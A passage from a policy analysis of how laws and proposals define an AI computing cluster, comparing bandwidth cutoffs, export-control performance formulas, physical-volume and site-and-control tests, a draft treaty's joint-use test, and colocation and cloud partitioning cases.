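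The ordinary meaning of "machine" includes servers without accelerators. These servers add almost nothing to a group's total performance, but a chain of connections can run through them, as in the earlier case of two halls that share only storage.

#### One link or all links

"Networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" could describe a single link or all the links between two machines. Checking each link separately is simpler, but it breaks up networks that divide each accelerator's connection into planes. Under the proposal's higher cutoff, step 3 of the algorithm would remove even the 200 Gbit/s planes in Oracle's example, which the order would keep. A campus with hundreds of thousands of accelerators would then count as thousands of separate racks, each far below 10^20 operations per second, a result the department is very unlikely to have intended.

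A rule that adds links together has to specify which links to add. A drafter could use the highest rate at which the network can carry data from one machine to another over all paths at once. If F(u, v) is that rate, machines u and v belong to the same cluster when F(u, v) > b, where b is the threshold speed. Adding only the links between the same two devices isn't enough, because the planes lead to different switches.

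This definition keeps the test transitive, because for any three machines

F(u, w) ≥ min(F(u, v), F(v, w)).

This is because F(u, w) equals the smallest cut bandwidth of any boundary between u and w. If machine v is on the same side of that smallest boundary as u, the boundary also separates v from w, so its cut bandwidth is at least F(v, w). If v is on the same side as w, the boundary separates u from v, so its cut bandwidth is at least F(u, v). So if a machine in hall B can exchange more than 300 Gbit/s with a machine in hall A and with a machine in hall C, the machines in halls A and C can also exchange more than 300 Gbit/s with each other.

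#### Switches

The sensible reading is that "transitively connected" includes paths through switches. Few people would call a switch a machine in this context, so if a chain could pass only through machines, every server in the three halls would be its own cluster. Google's TPUs would still form large groups because they have direct links to their neighbors, and it would be strange to write that distinction into law.

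Oversubscription is harder to handle. If the cutoff means a rate that each accelerator can rely on under full load, a hall with the earlier 3:1 design, which guarantees only 133 Gbit/s beyond the leaf switch, would count as about 830 clusters. With 400 Gbit/s ports, any ratio above 1.33:1 would split the hall. Meta's Prometheus buildings, with about 89 Gbit/s per accelerator between them, would also be separate clusters, although Meta connected them to work together. Reading the cutoff as link speed fits the proposal's wording better and is much easier to check, but it ignores how many machines share the link.

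#### Installed and enabled ports

The proposal applies the words "theoretical maximum" to computing performance but not to the network. This is the only evidence in the text on whether a port's installed or configured speed counts, and it suggests that network speed means the speed at which the links actually run. If so, a company could change the number of clusters on its campus several times a day by reconfiguring ports.

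The reporting schedule reduces this problem a little. Companies would have had to report each quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, so a plan to turn on a port in four months would belong in the current report. But it isn't clear that turning on a port between two halls a company already owns counts as "developing" a cluster. If it doesn't, the company could join the halls into one large cluster without having to notify the department.

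Counting every installed port would give a steadier answer but overstate the size of the cluster, because switches often have spare ports with nothing plugged in. A reasonable compromise would be to count only ports connected by fiber, and to rate each connection at the highest speed that the equipment at both ends supports.

### The public comments

Comments on the proposal gave the department little help with these questions. The industry group comments in CCIA (2024), SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) objected to quarterly reports and asked for more protection of confidential information, but none discussed the connectivity clause. CCIA and SIIA wanted a consistent way to measure computing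 power but didn't ask for one for connections.

All three did raise the question of whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. Under the Federal Register notice, a company with no changes could send a simple statement saying so, which partly resolves the question. But whether anything has changed depends on where a cluster ends. If a company reports two halls as separate clusters and then connects them, it now has one cluster with twice the capacity, without having bought any new accelerators.

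Two research groups focused on other issues. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* lists four recommendations, mainly about who should be able to report to the department and how it should share what it learns. Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects.

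### Fast backbones and whole companies

Because the proposal has no location requirement, it can cover a campus with several buildings, but it also has no explicit limit on distance. The backbone links between a large company's data centers commonly exceed the cutoff. For example, a company could have ten data centers on three continents, each with 15,000 accelerators that perform 10^15 operations per second. Each site would have 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second, far below the threshold. If a 400 Gbit/s link connected each site to the next, the algorithm would find one cluster with 1.5 × 10^20. Yet if all the accelerators at one site shared such a link, each would get only about 27 Mbit/s.

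Large networks exchange traffic through ports of 400 Gbit/s, so an unbroken series of fast links could run from one company's accelerators to a competitor's. Only the requirement that someone acquire, develop or possess the cluster would then keep the two companies' machines from counting as one cluster. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal never mentions subsidiaries, so it is also uncertain what counts as one company.

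A defender of the proposal could reply that a backbone isn't "data center networking". Engineers often use that phrase for the network inside a data center and call the links between sites "data center interconnect" or a wide-area network. Step 3 would then erase the backbone links whatever their speed, leaving ten clusters. The order's reporting duty supports this reply, because companies had to give the location of each cluster, and a cluster on three continents has no single location. (The proposal repeats that duty in its introduction, but the topics it lists for the department's follow-up questions are all about models.)

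The order's wording is also an argument against the reply, because it required both "data center networking" and a single data center. If data center networking never extended beyond one data center, the location requirement would have added very little. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a legal text some effect, so a court could conclude that the department removed the requirement to count links between data centers. Manufacturers also use "data center networking" broadly. Cisco's *Data Center Networking for the AI Era*, for example, includes optics that reach more than 1,000 kilometers.

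Microsoft's AI WAN is hard to classify. Excluding it as a wide-area network would leave out one of the clearest examples of a network that makes distant sites work together. But if it were included because of its purpose, officials would have to find out what each fast link is for, and speed alone would no longer decide the result. The phrase "data center networking" is probably enough to exclude an ordinary backbone, but it is too vague to settle the status of a network like Microsoft's.

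Treating a whole company as one cluster would still serve the proposal's main purpose, which is to count the companies able to develop powerful models. A company with 150,000 accelerators may well belong in that count even if the accelerators are spread across ten sites. But if the aim is to find companies with a lot of hardware, adding up everything each company owns is simpler than checking how its machines are connected. The department's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds doesn't show which reading it had in mind, since few companies in 2024 owned the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in total.

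Drafters can add a geographic limit. H.R. 9340, a House bill on the cost of grid upgrades, adds up electricity demand "at a single site or campus", according to the trade publication BTW Media. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* includes communications equipment only if it is at the facility and dedicated to supporting the computing, storage or network equipment there. If the proposal used the House bill's wording, it would still combine the three halls on one campus but not the ten distant sites. It would also exclude Microsoft's AI WAN, so a government that wanted to count training across distant sites would need a separate rule.

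## Other tests: type of interconnect, physical space, ownership and joint use

U.S. officials had to decide which processors count as one computer long before anyone proposed registering AI clusters, because the government restricts exports of powerful computers and needs a way to add up the processors in each one. Some of the export rules are based on the type of network between processors, and others on the space the equipment fills. Recent AI proposals are based instead on who owns a site or which machines work together. All of these tests avoid some of the measurement that a bandwidth cutoff requires, but each would miscount some clusters that a good network test would count correctly.

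### Type of interconnect

#### Weighted connections, 1991 to 2006

From 1991 to 2006, the Commerce Department rated computers for export by their *composite theoretical performance* (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the control list from around 2001, set the basic limit at 6,500 MTOPS. To rate a computer, a seller listed its processors from fastest to slowest, counted the fastest in full and added only part of each of the others:

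CTP = P_1 + C_2 P_2 + … + C_n P_n,

where P_i is the performance of processor i and C_i is its weight. If the processors shared one memory, every weight was 0.75. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, the weight also depended on the speed of the channels:

C_i = a_i × min(S_i ÷ 20, 1).

Here S_i is the combined speed of all channels attached to processor i, in megabytes per second (MB/s). The factor a_i was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256 and 0.30 for any beyond that, presumably because large groups are harder to use efficiently. Sellers did not add processors connected only through a local area network.

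For 256 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, the formula gives very different ratings:

| How the processors connect | CTP, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Shared memory | 192,250 |
| Channels totaling 20 MB/s or more per processor | 129,850 |
| Channels totaling 10 MB/s per processor | 69,550 |
| Local area network | 1,000 |

(The third row includes an exception that gave processors 2 to 12 their full weight if each exceeded 50 MTOPS.)

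Under this formula, slightly slower channels lowered the rating only slightly, whereas a bandwidth cutoff changes the answer completely at a single speed. The formula also added up all of a processor's channels, so splitting one connection into several slower planes would not have lowered the rating.

A drafter could use similar weights for data halls. Suppose that the largest hall counts in full, and that each other hall counts in full only if it has at least 1.2 Tbit/s to its neighbor, the rate from the earlier trillion-parameter example. Below that rate, its weight shrinks in proportion. If 400 Gbit/s joins each pair of neighboring halls, the three-hall campus has a weighted capacity of

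4 × 10^19 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 6.7 × 10^19 operations per second,

which is below the 10^20 threshold. The campus would pass the threshold once the connections exceeded 900 Gbit/s. The weights would only approximate the speed of real training, since in the earlier example a 400 Gbit/s link added no speed at all. They would still be closer to the truth than a rule that counts a hall either fully or not at all.

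The weak point of such a formula is the speed required for full weight. CTP's 20 MB/s equals 0.16 Gbit/s, and a single 400 Gbit/s port is 2,500 times as fast, so every modern AI server would get full weight. Thresholds like this can stay in the rules for a long time. The list from around 2001 also covered equipment designed to connect computers at more than 80 MB/s (0.64 Gbit/s), and a 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, contains the same figure.

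The performance limit also became outdated quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many desktops were above the 2001 limit.

#### Standard and proprietary networks, from 2006

In April 2006 the bureau replaced CTP with *adjusted peak performance* (APP). The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, had agreed on the new formula a few months earlier. It is much simpler:

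APP = Σ W_i R_i, summed over every processor i that counts.

R_i is the processor's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic. W_i is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), where one teraflop is 10^12 operations per second.

The type of network now determines which processors count, and channel speed no longer appears in the formula. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), sellers had to add together all the servers on a proprietary high-performance network, such as SGI's NUMAlink or IBM's High Performance Switch, but not those on "common, industry-standard" networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. A cluster on one of these standard networks had the rating of its fastest server.

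The guide's examples show how much this matters. A 2.6 GHz Opteron processor performs two operations per cycle, so its rating is

2.6 × 10^9 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.56 × 10^9 weighted operations per second, or 0.00156 WT.

Now take 4,096 processors with that rating:

| System | Processors that count | APP |
|---|---|---|
| Cray XT3, with a proprietary network | 4,096 | 6.39 WT |
| Ethernet cluster with four processors per server | 4 | 0.006 WT |

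The control level was 0.75 WT. The Cray is at more than eight times that level, while the Ethernet cluster is at less than 1% of it. An Ethernet cluster of these processors could not exceed the level at any size, whereas 481 of them would be enough on the Cray network.

Some systems used both kinds of network. The SGI Altix 4700 could have 10,240 processors in 20 groups of 512, with NUMAlink inside each group and InfiniBand and Ethernet between groups. The bureau counted only one group and rated the whole system at 0.98 WT. Adding all 20 groups would have given 19.7 WT.

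Officials excluded Ethernet clusters even though they knew such clusters could be powerful. In announcing the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) pointed out that clusters of ordinary computers in China were already among the fastest in the world. A foreign buyer could assemble one from parts that many companies sold, so a U.S. license requirement would have stopped very little. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the alternative of restricting switches, network cards and fiber optics. Critics replied that this equipment was cheap and easy to buy elsewhere. The computer industry thought the government could control only some high-end network technology, because it was proprietary and buyers depended on the manufacturer's support.

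The distinction between standard and proprietary networks therefore followed what the government could keep from foreign buyers. That is a sensible basis for an export rule but a poor one for a registration rule, which is meant to find out what a set of machines can do. If the halls in the example use InfiniBand, the 2006 test would divide each into 5,000 clusters of eight accelerators, even though InfiniBand gives every accelerator 400 Gbit/s. Google's 9,600-chip superpod would be one cluster because Google designed its network. The result for Huawei's Atlas 960E would depend on whether the buyer connected the SuperPoDs with RoCE or UnifiedBus.

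#### Why officials rejected a bandwidth formula

Officials considered formulas that included the bandwidth between processors before they settled on APP. They rejected these and several other alternatives, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said either "raised definitional problems" or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. Some CTP ratings already required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the answer. The bureau wanted a rating that was easy to calculate, didn't depend on software and gave a single number that the government could audit.

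The objection about confidential data is weaker for a reporting law. In 2006 the aim was to let sellers rate most computers from public brochures, but an operator that reports its own cluster knows which switches and cables it bought. Definitions are still a problem, because the two U.S. clauses with bandwidth cutoffs leave open what counts as a machine, which links to add together, and whether to use a port's installed or configured speed. Officials avoided such questions in 2006 by leaving bandwidth out.

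The 2006 guide suggests how to treat configured speeds. If a computer had several operating modes, the seller had to use the fastest. Extra performance that only the manufacturer could unlock didn't count until it was unlocked. A network rule could likewise count each port at the highest speed the operator can select without buying anything. The guide also excluded processors kept as spares, which is a useful precedent because AI racks now often hold a few accelerators in reserve.

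The capacity limits in APP are now as outdated as those in CTP. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. Multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives a single H100 an APP of about 20 WT, three times that of the 4,096-processor Cray.

### Physical space

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of chips and other items for use in supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a computing system with at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope" (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The regulations still had the same figures in August 2026.

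A note from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives an example of the volume, based on racks that measure 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet:

- Each rack fills 4 × 4 × 6.5 = 104 cubic feet.
- The envelope holds 41,600 ÷ 104 = 400 racks.
- The racks cover 400 × 16 = 6,400 square feet of floor.

These figures agree with the bureau's. The envelope may also include the empty floor space between racks and, for a system on several levels, the adjacent floors.

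An inspector could apply most of this test with a floor plan and a list of chips, without tracing any cables. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. With four servers to a rack, they would take up 47 racks, which would easily fit inside the envelope. Each hall in the example clearly contains a supercomputer.

The number of supercomputers in the hall is much less clear. At four servers per rack, a hall of 40,000 H100s has 1,250 racks, too many for one envelope. If the racks take up half the floor, the hall is the size of about six envelopes. The definition gives a volume but no shape, so an official could divide the room in many ways, and any group of 1,500 H100s could qualify. This hardly matters for export control, because a seller only needs to know whether a chip will end up in any supercomputer, but someone keeping a register of clusters needs to know where each one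 ends.

The volume would also limit the size of a cluster. Even with no aisles, 400 racks of this kind hold 12,800 H100s, which perform about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A law that used this volume as the boundary and 10^20 as the threshold could never cover a cluster of H100s. It could cover newer chips, since 400 Vera Rubin racks perform about 1.15 × 10^20. So under a test of space, the same room can go from exempt to reportable when its owner replaces the chips, even if the network stays the same.

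The 2022 definition doesn't rely on space alone. The regulations define a *system* as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". Two racks that stand side by side but share no work are not one system, so officials still have to know something about how the machines operate. The bureau's notes describe a typical supercomputer as thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores connected by a network, but give no minimum speed. (The same 2022 rule did use bandwidth to decide which individual chips to control.)

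#### One building or several

The 2022 rule also restricted exports to advanced chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) counted each building as a separate facility, even if the buildings shared an address and an owner, so a restricted production line affected everything in its own building but nothing in the others. Sellers still had to take reasonable care to find out which building their goods would go to.

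The bureau qualified this answer within two years, in a December 2024 rule. Under the rule, a building's physical connection to an advanced chip factory is a warning sign for sellers. They must treat the two buildings as one facility unless the bureau issues an opinion that resolves the concern, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

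For data centers, counting each building separately would be simple but would miss any cluster that spans several buildings, such as Meta's Prometheus. Copying the 2024 rule would join nearly all data centers together, because almost every one has some fiber and fiber counts as a physical connection, unless the law also set a minimum capacity. The rule's presumption is more useful. A law could presume that neighboring halls with a fast link are one cluster, then let the owner show that the link carries only storage traffic or customers' requests. If a network's purpose was ambiguous, the company that understands it best would have to explain it.

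### Ownership and site

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the AI data center moratorium bill, on March 25, 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed certain safeguards. It doesn't use the word "cluster", but its definition of an AI data center does the same job. The U.S. Senate text groups buildings and equipment that meet three conditions:

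- **Site.** They are on one site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected".
- **Control.** The same entity owns or operates them, or entities under common control do, whether the facility has one occupant or several.
- **Use or size.** They develop or run AI models "at scale", or they exceed 20 MW and have either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts.

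The bill would clearly treat the three halls in the example as one data center, because they share a site and an owner and the company uses them for AI. No one would have to inspect the network switches to decide this, and the company couldn't change the result by slowing a link or moving a job.

At about 40 MW, each hall would exceed the bill's power limit on its own, so the bill would apply whether or not the halls are combined. Combining would matter for smaller halls, such as three 8 MW halls with about 8,000 H100s each, which would be under the limit separately but over it together, at 24 MW. The bill would also cover halls below the limit if they run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define.

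The main uncertainty about what counts as a site is the phrase "otherwise connected". If it includes fiber, a company's data centers across the country could count as one site, because its backbone connects them. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly, because it follows "contiguous" and "adjacent", which describe land, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. On that reading, a road or tunnel might connect two plots, but a cable probably would not. The bill would then combine the halls on one campus but leave out a data center 20 kilometers away, regardless of the bandwidth between them.

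The bill doesn't define "control" either, but other rules show how it could. For encryption exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a foreign company as a U.S. subsidiary if a U.S. entity meets any of several tests, such as holding at least 25% of the voting shares when no one else holds as much, running the company under an exclusive management contract, or having the power to appoint most of its board. Tests this specific would help with large AI sites, where one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the right to use them. The sponsor seems to have expected complicated ownership, since the bill's quarterly reports would have to list "all financial vehicles involved" in running each data center.

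A test based on ownership and site can wrongly combine clusters or wrongly split them. It counts two halls with the same owner and site as one cluster even if no network links them, though a company might isolate one hall for a customer with secret data. It also separates two halls with different owners, even if the owners connect them with thousands of fibers and train one model together. A network test would classify both cases correctly. But a test of ownership and site works well for laws about electricity, water or noise, since those effects don't depend on the network.

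This helps explain why the 2026 bills on environmental reports and electricity costs use similar boundaries. Their definitions are weak evidence of how Congress would define a cluster in a law on AI capabilities.

### Joint use

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In its original form, the treaty would have required countries to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", defined as any set of AI chips or "networked cluster" with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. (A later version adds a limit on memory.) Chips form a networked cluster if any one of these conditions holds:

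- They are physically co-located.
- The total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

S. 4214 requires both common control and a shared or connected site. Under the draft treaty, meeting any one condition is enough, so each additional condition widens the group. Two servers in the same building count together even without a cable between them, and two servers on different continents count together if they share a job, even over a slow connection.

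The definition ends with examples of covered clusters, including a single GB200 NVL72 rack and three H100 servers in the same building. Two of those servers would have exactly 16 H100s, so the third is needed to exceed 16 and bring them under the treaty. The server example also suggests that "co-located" means in the same building, although the draft doesn't say so directly.

Unlike the Commerce Department, the drafters gave a reason for their cutoff. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that they chose a speed between those of AI networks and ordinary internet connections because they wanted to catch clusters that could train a dangerous model but avoid accidentally covering ordinary people.

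The wording has two problems. First, "any set of AI chips" could literally include 17 unrelated H100s in 17 different countries. That would make the rest of the definition pointless, so the drafters can't have meant it. Second, the word "aggregate" in the bandwidth condition is ambiguous. Suppose 26 small offices each have one H100 and an ordinary 1 Gbit/s internet connection. If an official adds up all the connections, the total is 26 Gbit/s and the offices form a cluster, even if they are unrelated. If the official looks at the bandwidth between any two offices, it is at most 1 Gbit/s and there is no cluster. The commentary compares 25 Gbit/s with the speed of one internet connection, which supports the second reading.

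#### What joint use catches and misses

The joint-use test comes closest to what a government wants to know. A bandwidth cutoff only shows that machines *could* cooperate, and it can miss jobs that need little bandwidth. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, two halls shared a trillion-parameter job over a connection that averaged about 53 Gbit/s. The Commerce Department's proposed cutoff of 300 Gbit/s could count those halls as two clusters, while a joint-use test would count them as one.

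The main difficulty with a joint-use test is proving joint use. An inspector can see a cable, but the records of which machines worked on which job are mainly in software that the operator controls. MIRI acknowledges this problem with its own draft treaty. The draft already banned large training runs on scattered groups of chips, but someone caught with one small group could deny that it was part of anything bigger.

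A joint-use test also needs a time limit. If it covers only jobs in progress, the number of clusters on a campus can change every day. If it covers every job the machines have ever shared, one short experiment would make two halls count as one cluster permanently. A drafter could choose a fixed period, such as the past 12 months, and add any joint job the company plans for the next six. The test would still count two halls separately if their owner could join them tomorrow but has no plan to.

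The law would also have to specify what kind of work counts. "Workloads" could include answering users' questions. Large companies route those requests to whichever data center has room, so all their sites arguably perform that workload together. This matters little in the draft treaty, whose threshold is so low that almost any AI data center exceeds it alone. In a law with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, the same word could make all of a company's data centers count as one cluster. Limiting the test to jobs that train a single model would avoid this.

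### One campus under every test

In the last version of the three-hall campus, one company owns the site. Halls A, B and C are in three adjacent buildings, and each has 40,000 H100s on an InfiniBand network. Three 400 Gbit/s links join A to B, and one 200 Gbit/s link joins B to C. The company trains a model on A and B together and uses C to answer customers' requests.

The table applies the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s, to every test, so that only the boundary varies. Several of these rules actually have much lower thresholds, and each hall alone would be large enough to meet those in S. 4214, the draft treaty and the supercomputer definition.

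| Test | What counts together | H100s in the largest cluster | Over 10^20? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order: links over 100 Gbit/s in one data center | A, B and C, if the campus is one data center | 120,000 | Yes | Treating each building as its own data center |
| 2024 proposal: links over 300 Gbit/s, each counted separately | A and B | 80,000 | No | Replacing the link between B and C with one of 400 Gbit/s |
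| CTP and APP: type of network | Each server | 8 | No | Replacing InfiniBand with a proprietary network throughout the campus |
| 2022 supercomputer definition: 41,600 cubic feet | Racks that work together within the envelope | At most about 12,800 | No | Installing much denser chips |
| 2023 chip-factory guidance, applied to data centers | Each building | 40,000 | No | Counting fiber as a physical connection, as the 2024 rule might |
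| S. 4214: site and control | A, B and C | 120,000 | Yes | Selling one hall to an unrelated company that runs it independently |
| Joint training alone | A and B | 80,000 | No | Adding C to the training job |
| Draft treaty: same building, over 25 Gbit/s, or shared work | A, B and C | 120,000 | Yes | Slowing the link between B and C to 25 Gbit/s and sharing no work across it |

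## Tenants in colocation facilities and shared clouds

In every example so far, one company owned the site and the machines. In a rented building, different companies may own the building, the chips and the network, and a further company may have the right to use them. A purely physical test can count the machines of unrelated companies as one cluster.

### Landlords, tenants and cables

The Colorado General Assembly sorts data centers into enterprise facilities, which a company runs for itself, colocation facilities, which rent out shared space, and cloud data centers, whose users reach the computers remotely. These types overlap, since a cloud provider may rent its space from a colocation landlord. Up to five parties can then have an interest in the same machines:

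- The **landlord** supplies the space, power and cooling, and runs cables between tenants.
- The **tenant** rents space and operates the equipment in it.
- The **network carrier** sells connections that leave the building.
- The **chip owner** may be the tenant, or a finance company that leases the chips to the tenant.
- The **cloud customer** rents the use of machines that it may never see.

Small tenants rent a cabinet or a *cage* (a fenced area with its own lock), and large ones may rent a whole hall. Two tenants can connect to each other by ordering a *cross-connect*, a cable that the landlord runs between them. According to *Cross Connect*, a product guide from Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, its cross-connects can also reach another Equinix building up to about 10 kilometers away. Each end of a cross-connect stops at a patch panel, a row of sockets where the landlord's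 cabling meets the tenant's. Many buildings also have a *meet-me room*, where carriers and tenants connect. Equinix uses a building's meet-me room to link its customers with companies that aren't its customers.

All of Equinix's new cross-connects are now single-mode fiber, which has no fixed speed. The tenants' own optics determine the speed, so the same cable can carry 10 Gbit/s one week and 400 Gbit/s the next. Other connections in these buildings do have rated speeds:

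| Connection | Speeds offered |
|---|---|
| Port on Equinix's shared switching network | 1, 10 or 100 Gbit/s, and 400 Gbit/s in some cities |
| Equinix link between buildings in one city | 1, 10 or 100 Gbit/s |
| Port on SwissIX, a Swiss internet exchange | Up to 10, 100 or 400 Gbit/s, depending on the building |

Equinix lists 400 Gbit/s ports in Dallas but not in Silicon Valley, so a single port could exceed the Commerce Department's proposed cutoff of 300 Gbit/s in one city but not the other. Customers can also combine up to eight ports, so whether they exceed the cutoff may depend on whether the law counts those ports together. The port figures come from Equinix's *Port Options and Availability*, Equinix's *Metro Connect* and SwissIX's *Available Port Speeds*.

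### Four arrangements

Suppose a building contains 120,000 H100s in two equal groups. Each group has a capacity of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, so only the two together exceed the threshold of 10^20. The table applies the proposed cutoff of 300 Gbit/s. Under the physical test, machines joined by fast links form one cluster, whoever owns them. The other test also requires the machines to be under common control.

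| Arrangement | Physical test | Physical test with common control |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated tenants with separate fabrics | Two clusters, or one if both have fast ports on the landlord's switches | Two clusters |
| Two tenants linked by fast cross-connects | One cluster, over the threshold | Two clusters |
| One tenant with two halls and fast links between them | One cluster, over the threshold | One cluster, over the threshold |
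| One cloud fabric that software divides between two customers | One cluster by its wiring, two by its settings | One if the provider has control, two if each customer does |

#### Unrelated tenants

A landlord's switches can connect unrelated tenants, just as fast backbones can connect competing companies. If each tenant rents a 400 Gbit/s port, they may count as one cluster under the physical test, even if they have never exchanged data. Requiring a cluster to be under common control avoids this result.

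A law about electricity can reasonably count unrelated tenants together. Florida's SB 484 applies to data centers with a peak load of at least 50 MW at a single location. FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold* explains that the law covers colocation tenants at such a location, but does not add up one customer's loads across several locations. A law about AI capabilities would usually need to count unrelated tenants separately and add up each customer's computing power across locations.

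#### Tenants with a cross-connect

A test based on common control gives the wrong answer if two companies use their cross-connects to train a model together. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, two halls of 40,000 H100s each needed 1.2 Tbit/s between them. Two tenants with 60,000 H100s each would finish each step faster and so need 1.8 Tbit/s, which five 400 Gbit/s links could carry. Equinix aims to install four to six cross-connects within 36 hours, so the tenants could go from separate clusters to a shared training job in less than two days, not counting work on their own equipment.

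The physical test would catch this, but it would also combine into one cluster many tenants who aren't training anything together. Companies mostly use cross-connects for ordinary purposes, such as exchanging internet traffic or reaching a cloud service. A drafter could keep the common-control requirement and add an exception for companies that agree to train a model jointly.

#### One tenant in several halls

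A single tenant's halls are the easiest case, because both tests give the same result. Equinix sells a separate product for linking one customer's scattered cages within a building. Both ends of the link must belong to the same entity or its affiliates, so Equinix already applies a kind of common-control test, though only for billing. Customers order the cables in bundles of at least 12. At 400 Gbit/s per cable, a bundle of 12 could carry 4.8 Tbit/s, more than twice what the shared job needs.

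If the links between the halls were slower than the cutoff, the halls would count as two clusters under both network tests. A site-and-control test like the one in S. 4214, which applies whether a site has one occupant or several, would still count them as one.

### How software divides a fabric

In the cloud arrangement, all 120,000 accelerators share one physical network, and the provider uses software to separate its customers. According to Cisco, providers don't build a separate cluster for each customer because one customer's accelerators could sit idle while another customer waited.

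On Ethernet, each switch holds a separate routing table for each customer, listing the destinations that customer's data can reach. If a packet enters through a port assigned to customer X, the switch uses only X's table, which contains no route to customer Y's machines. Packets from both customers can still travel over the same fiber between switches, because each packet carries a number that identifies its customer.

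Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* gives an example with three customers, four servers and eight leaf switches. The network has a rail layout, so every server connects to all eight switches and all three customers share every switch. The routing tables divide this single physical network into three separate networks, one for each customer.

The switches can't separate customers who share a server. Juniper warns that a job may use the wrong network card and send its data into another customer's network. Renting out whole servers avoids this problem.

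On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns *partition keys* to ports. Two ports can exchange data only if they share a key, "regardless of physical connectivity", according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*. A customer's server can't give itself a key. In a post on InfiniBand security, NVIDIA describes customers as "cryptographically and logically separated", but according to its security guidelines, the keys are access tokens and play no part in encryption, so the separation depends on permissions that the provider controls.

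Software can divide a scale-up fabric too. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to split a rack of 72 accelerators into two groups of 36 that cannot reach each other over NVLink. Separating the two groups on the other networks takes additional settings.

#### How fast the boundary can move

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Move machines to another InfiniBand partition | About a minute, with default settings |
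| Repartition an NVLink rack | A maintenance window, with a reset of the accelerators |
| Install up to three Equinix cross-connects | 24 hours |
| Install four to six | 36 hours |

The one-minute figure applies to NVIDIA's Infra Controller, software for running shared AI data centers. By default, a monitoring program checks every 60 seconds for changes that customers have requested and applies them. Setting up the whole system takes longer. Cisco's *Building AI/ML Data Center Fabric using VXLAN EVPN for GPUaaS* reports that automation cut setup time on an Ethernet fabric from days to hours.

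Two customers can't merge their InfiniBand partitions themselves, because the software checks that a partition belongs to the customer who wants to use it. The provider could presumably merge them by moving all the machines into one account. Ethernet is more flexible. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* lists "peering", which opens a route between two private networks, among the tasks customers can perform themselves.

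### Wired or enabled

As with optical switches and adjustable ports, a law has to count either every possible connection or only the enabled ones. The cloud fabric in the example is always one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second if the law counts every possible connection, but it is two clusters of 6 × 10^19, neither above the threshold, if the law counts only enabled ones. If one customer leaves and the other rents all 120,000 accelerators, changing the settings can merge the two clusters within minutes.

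Counting only enabled connections can also split one customer's machines into several clusters. NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations* says that machines in different partitions can't communicate, even if they belong to the same customer, and that NVIDIA expects customers to create about one partition per workload. A customer who rented all 120,000 accelerators and divided them into three equal partitions would have three clusters below the threshold, but could merge them in about a minute. A rule based on settings should therefore count as one cluster all the machines that a customer could connect without the provider's permission.

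Wiring is the better basis for a hardware register because it shows what the provider could make available to a single customer. It doesn't show who can use the cluster, so a government that wants to know this could also require the provider to report the largest number of connected accelerators each customer held at any time during the quarter.

A provider that counted only on the last day of the quarter could miss a customer that rented the whole fabric, finished a training run of 10^26 operations and left. At 45% of their theoretical maximum, about the rate in Meta's large test, 120,000 H100s would perform that many operations in roughly three weeks. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the customer might still have to report the run, because the duty to report large training runs doesn't depend on who has the hardware.

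### "Acquiring, developing, or coming into possession"

The Federal Register notice defines the "covered U.S. person" who must report a cluster, but it does not define the three activities that trigger the duty. A tenant that buys its own machines and connects them clearly qualifies, but it is less certain whether the other parties do.

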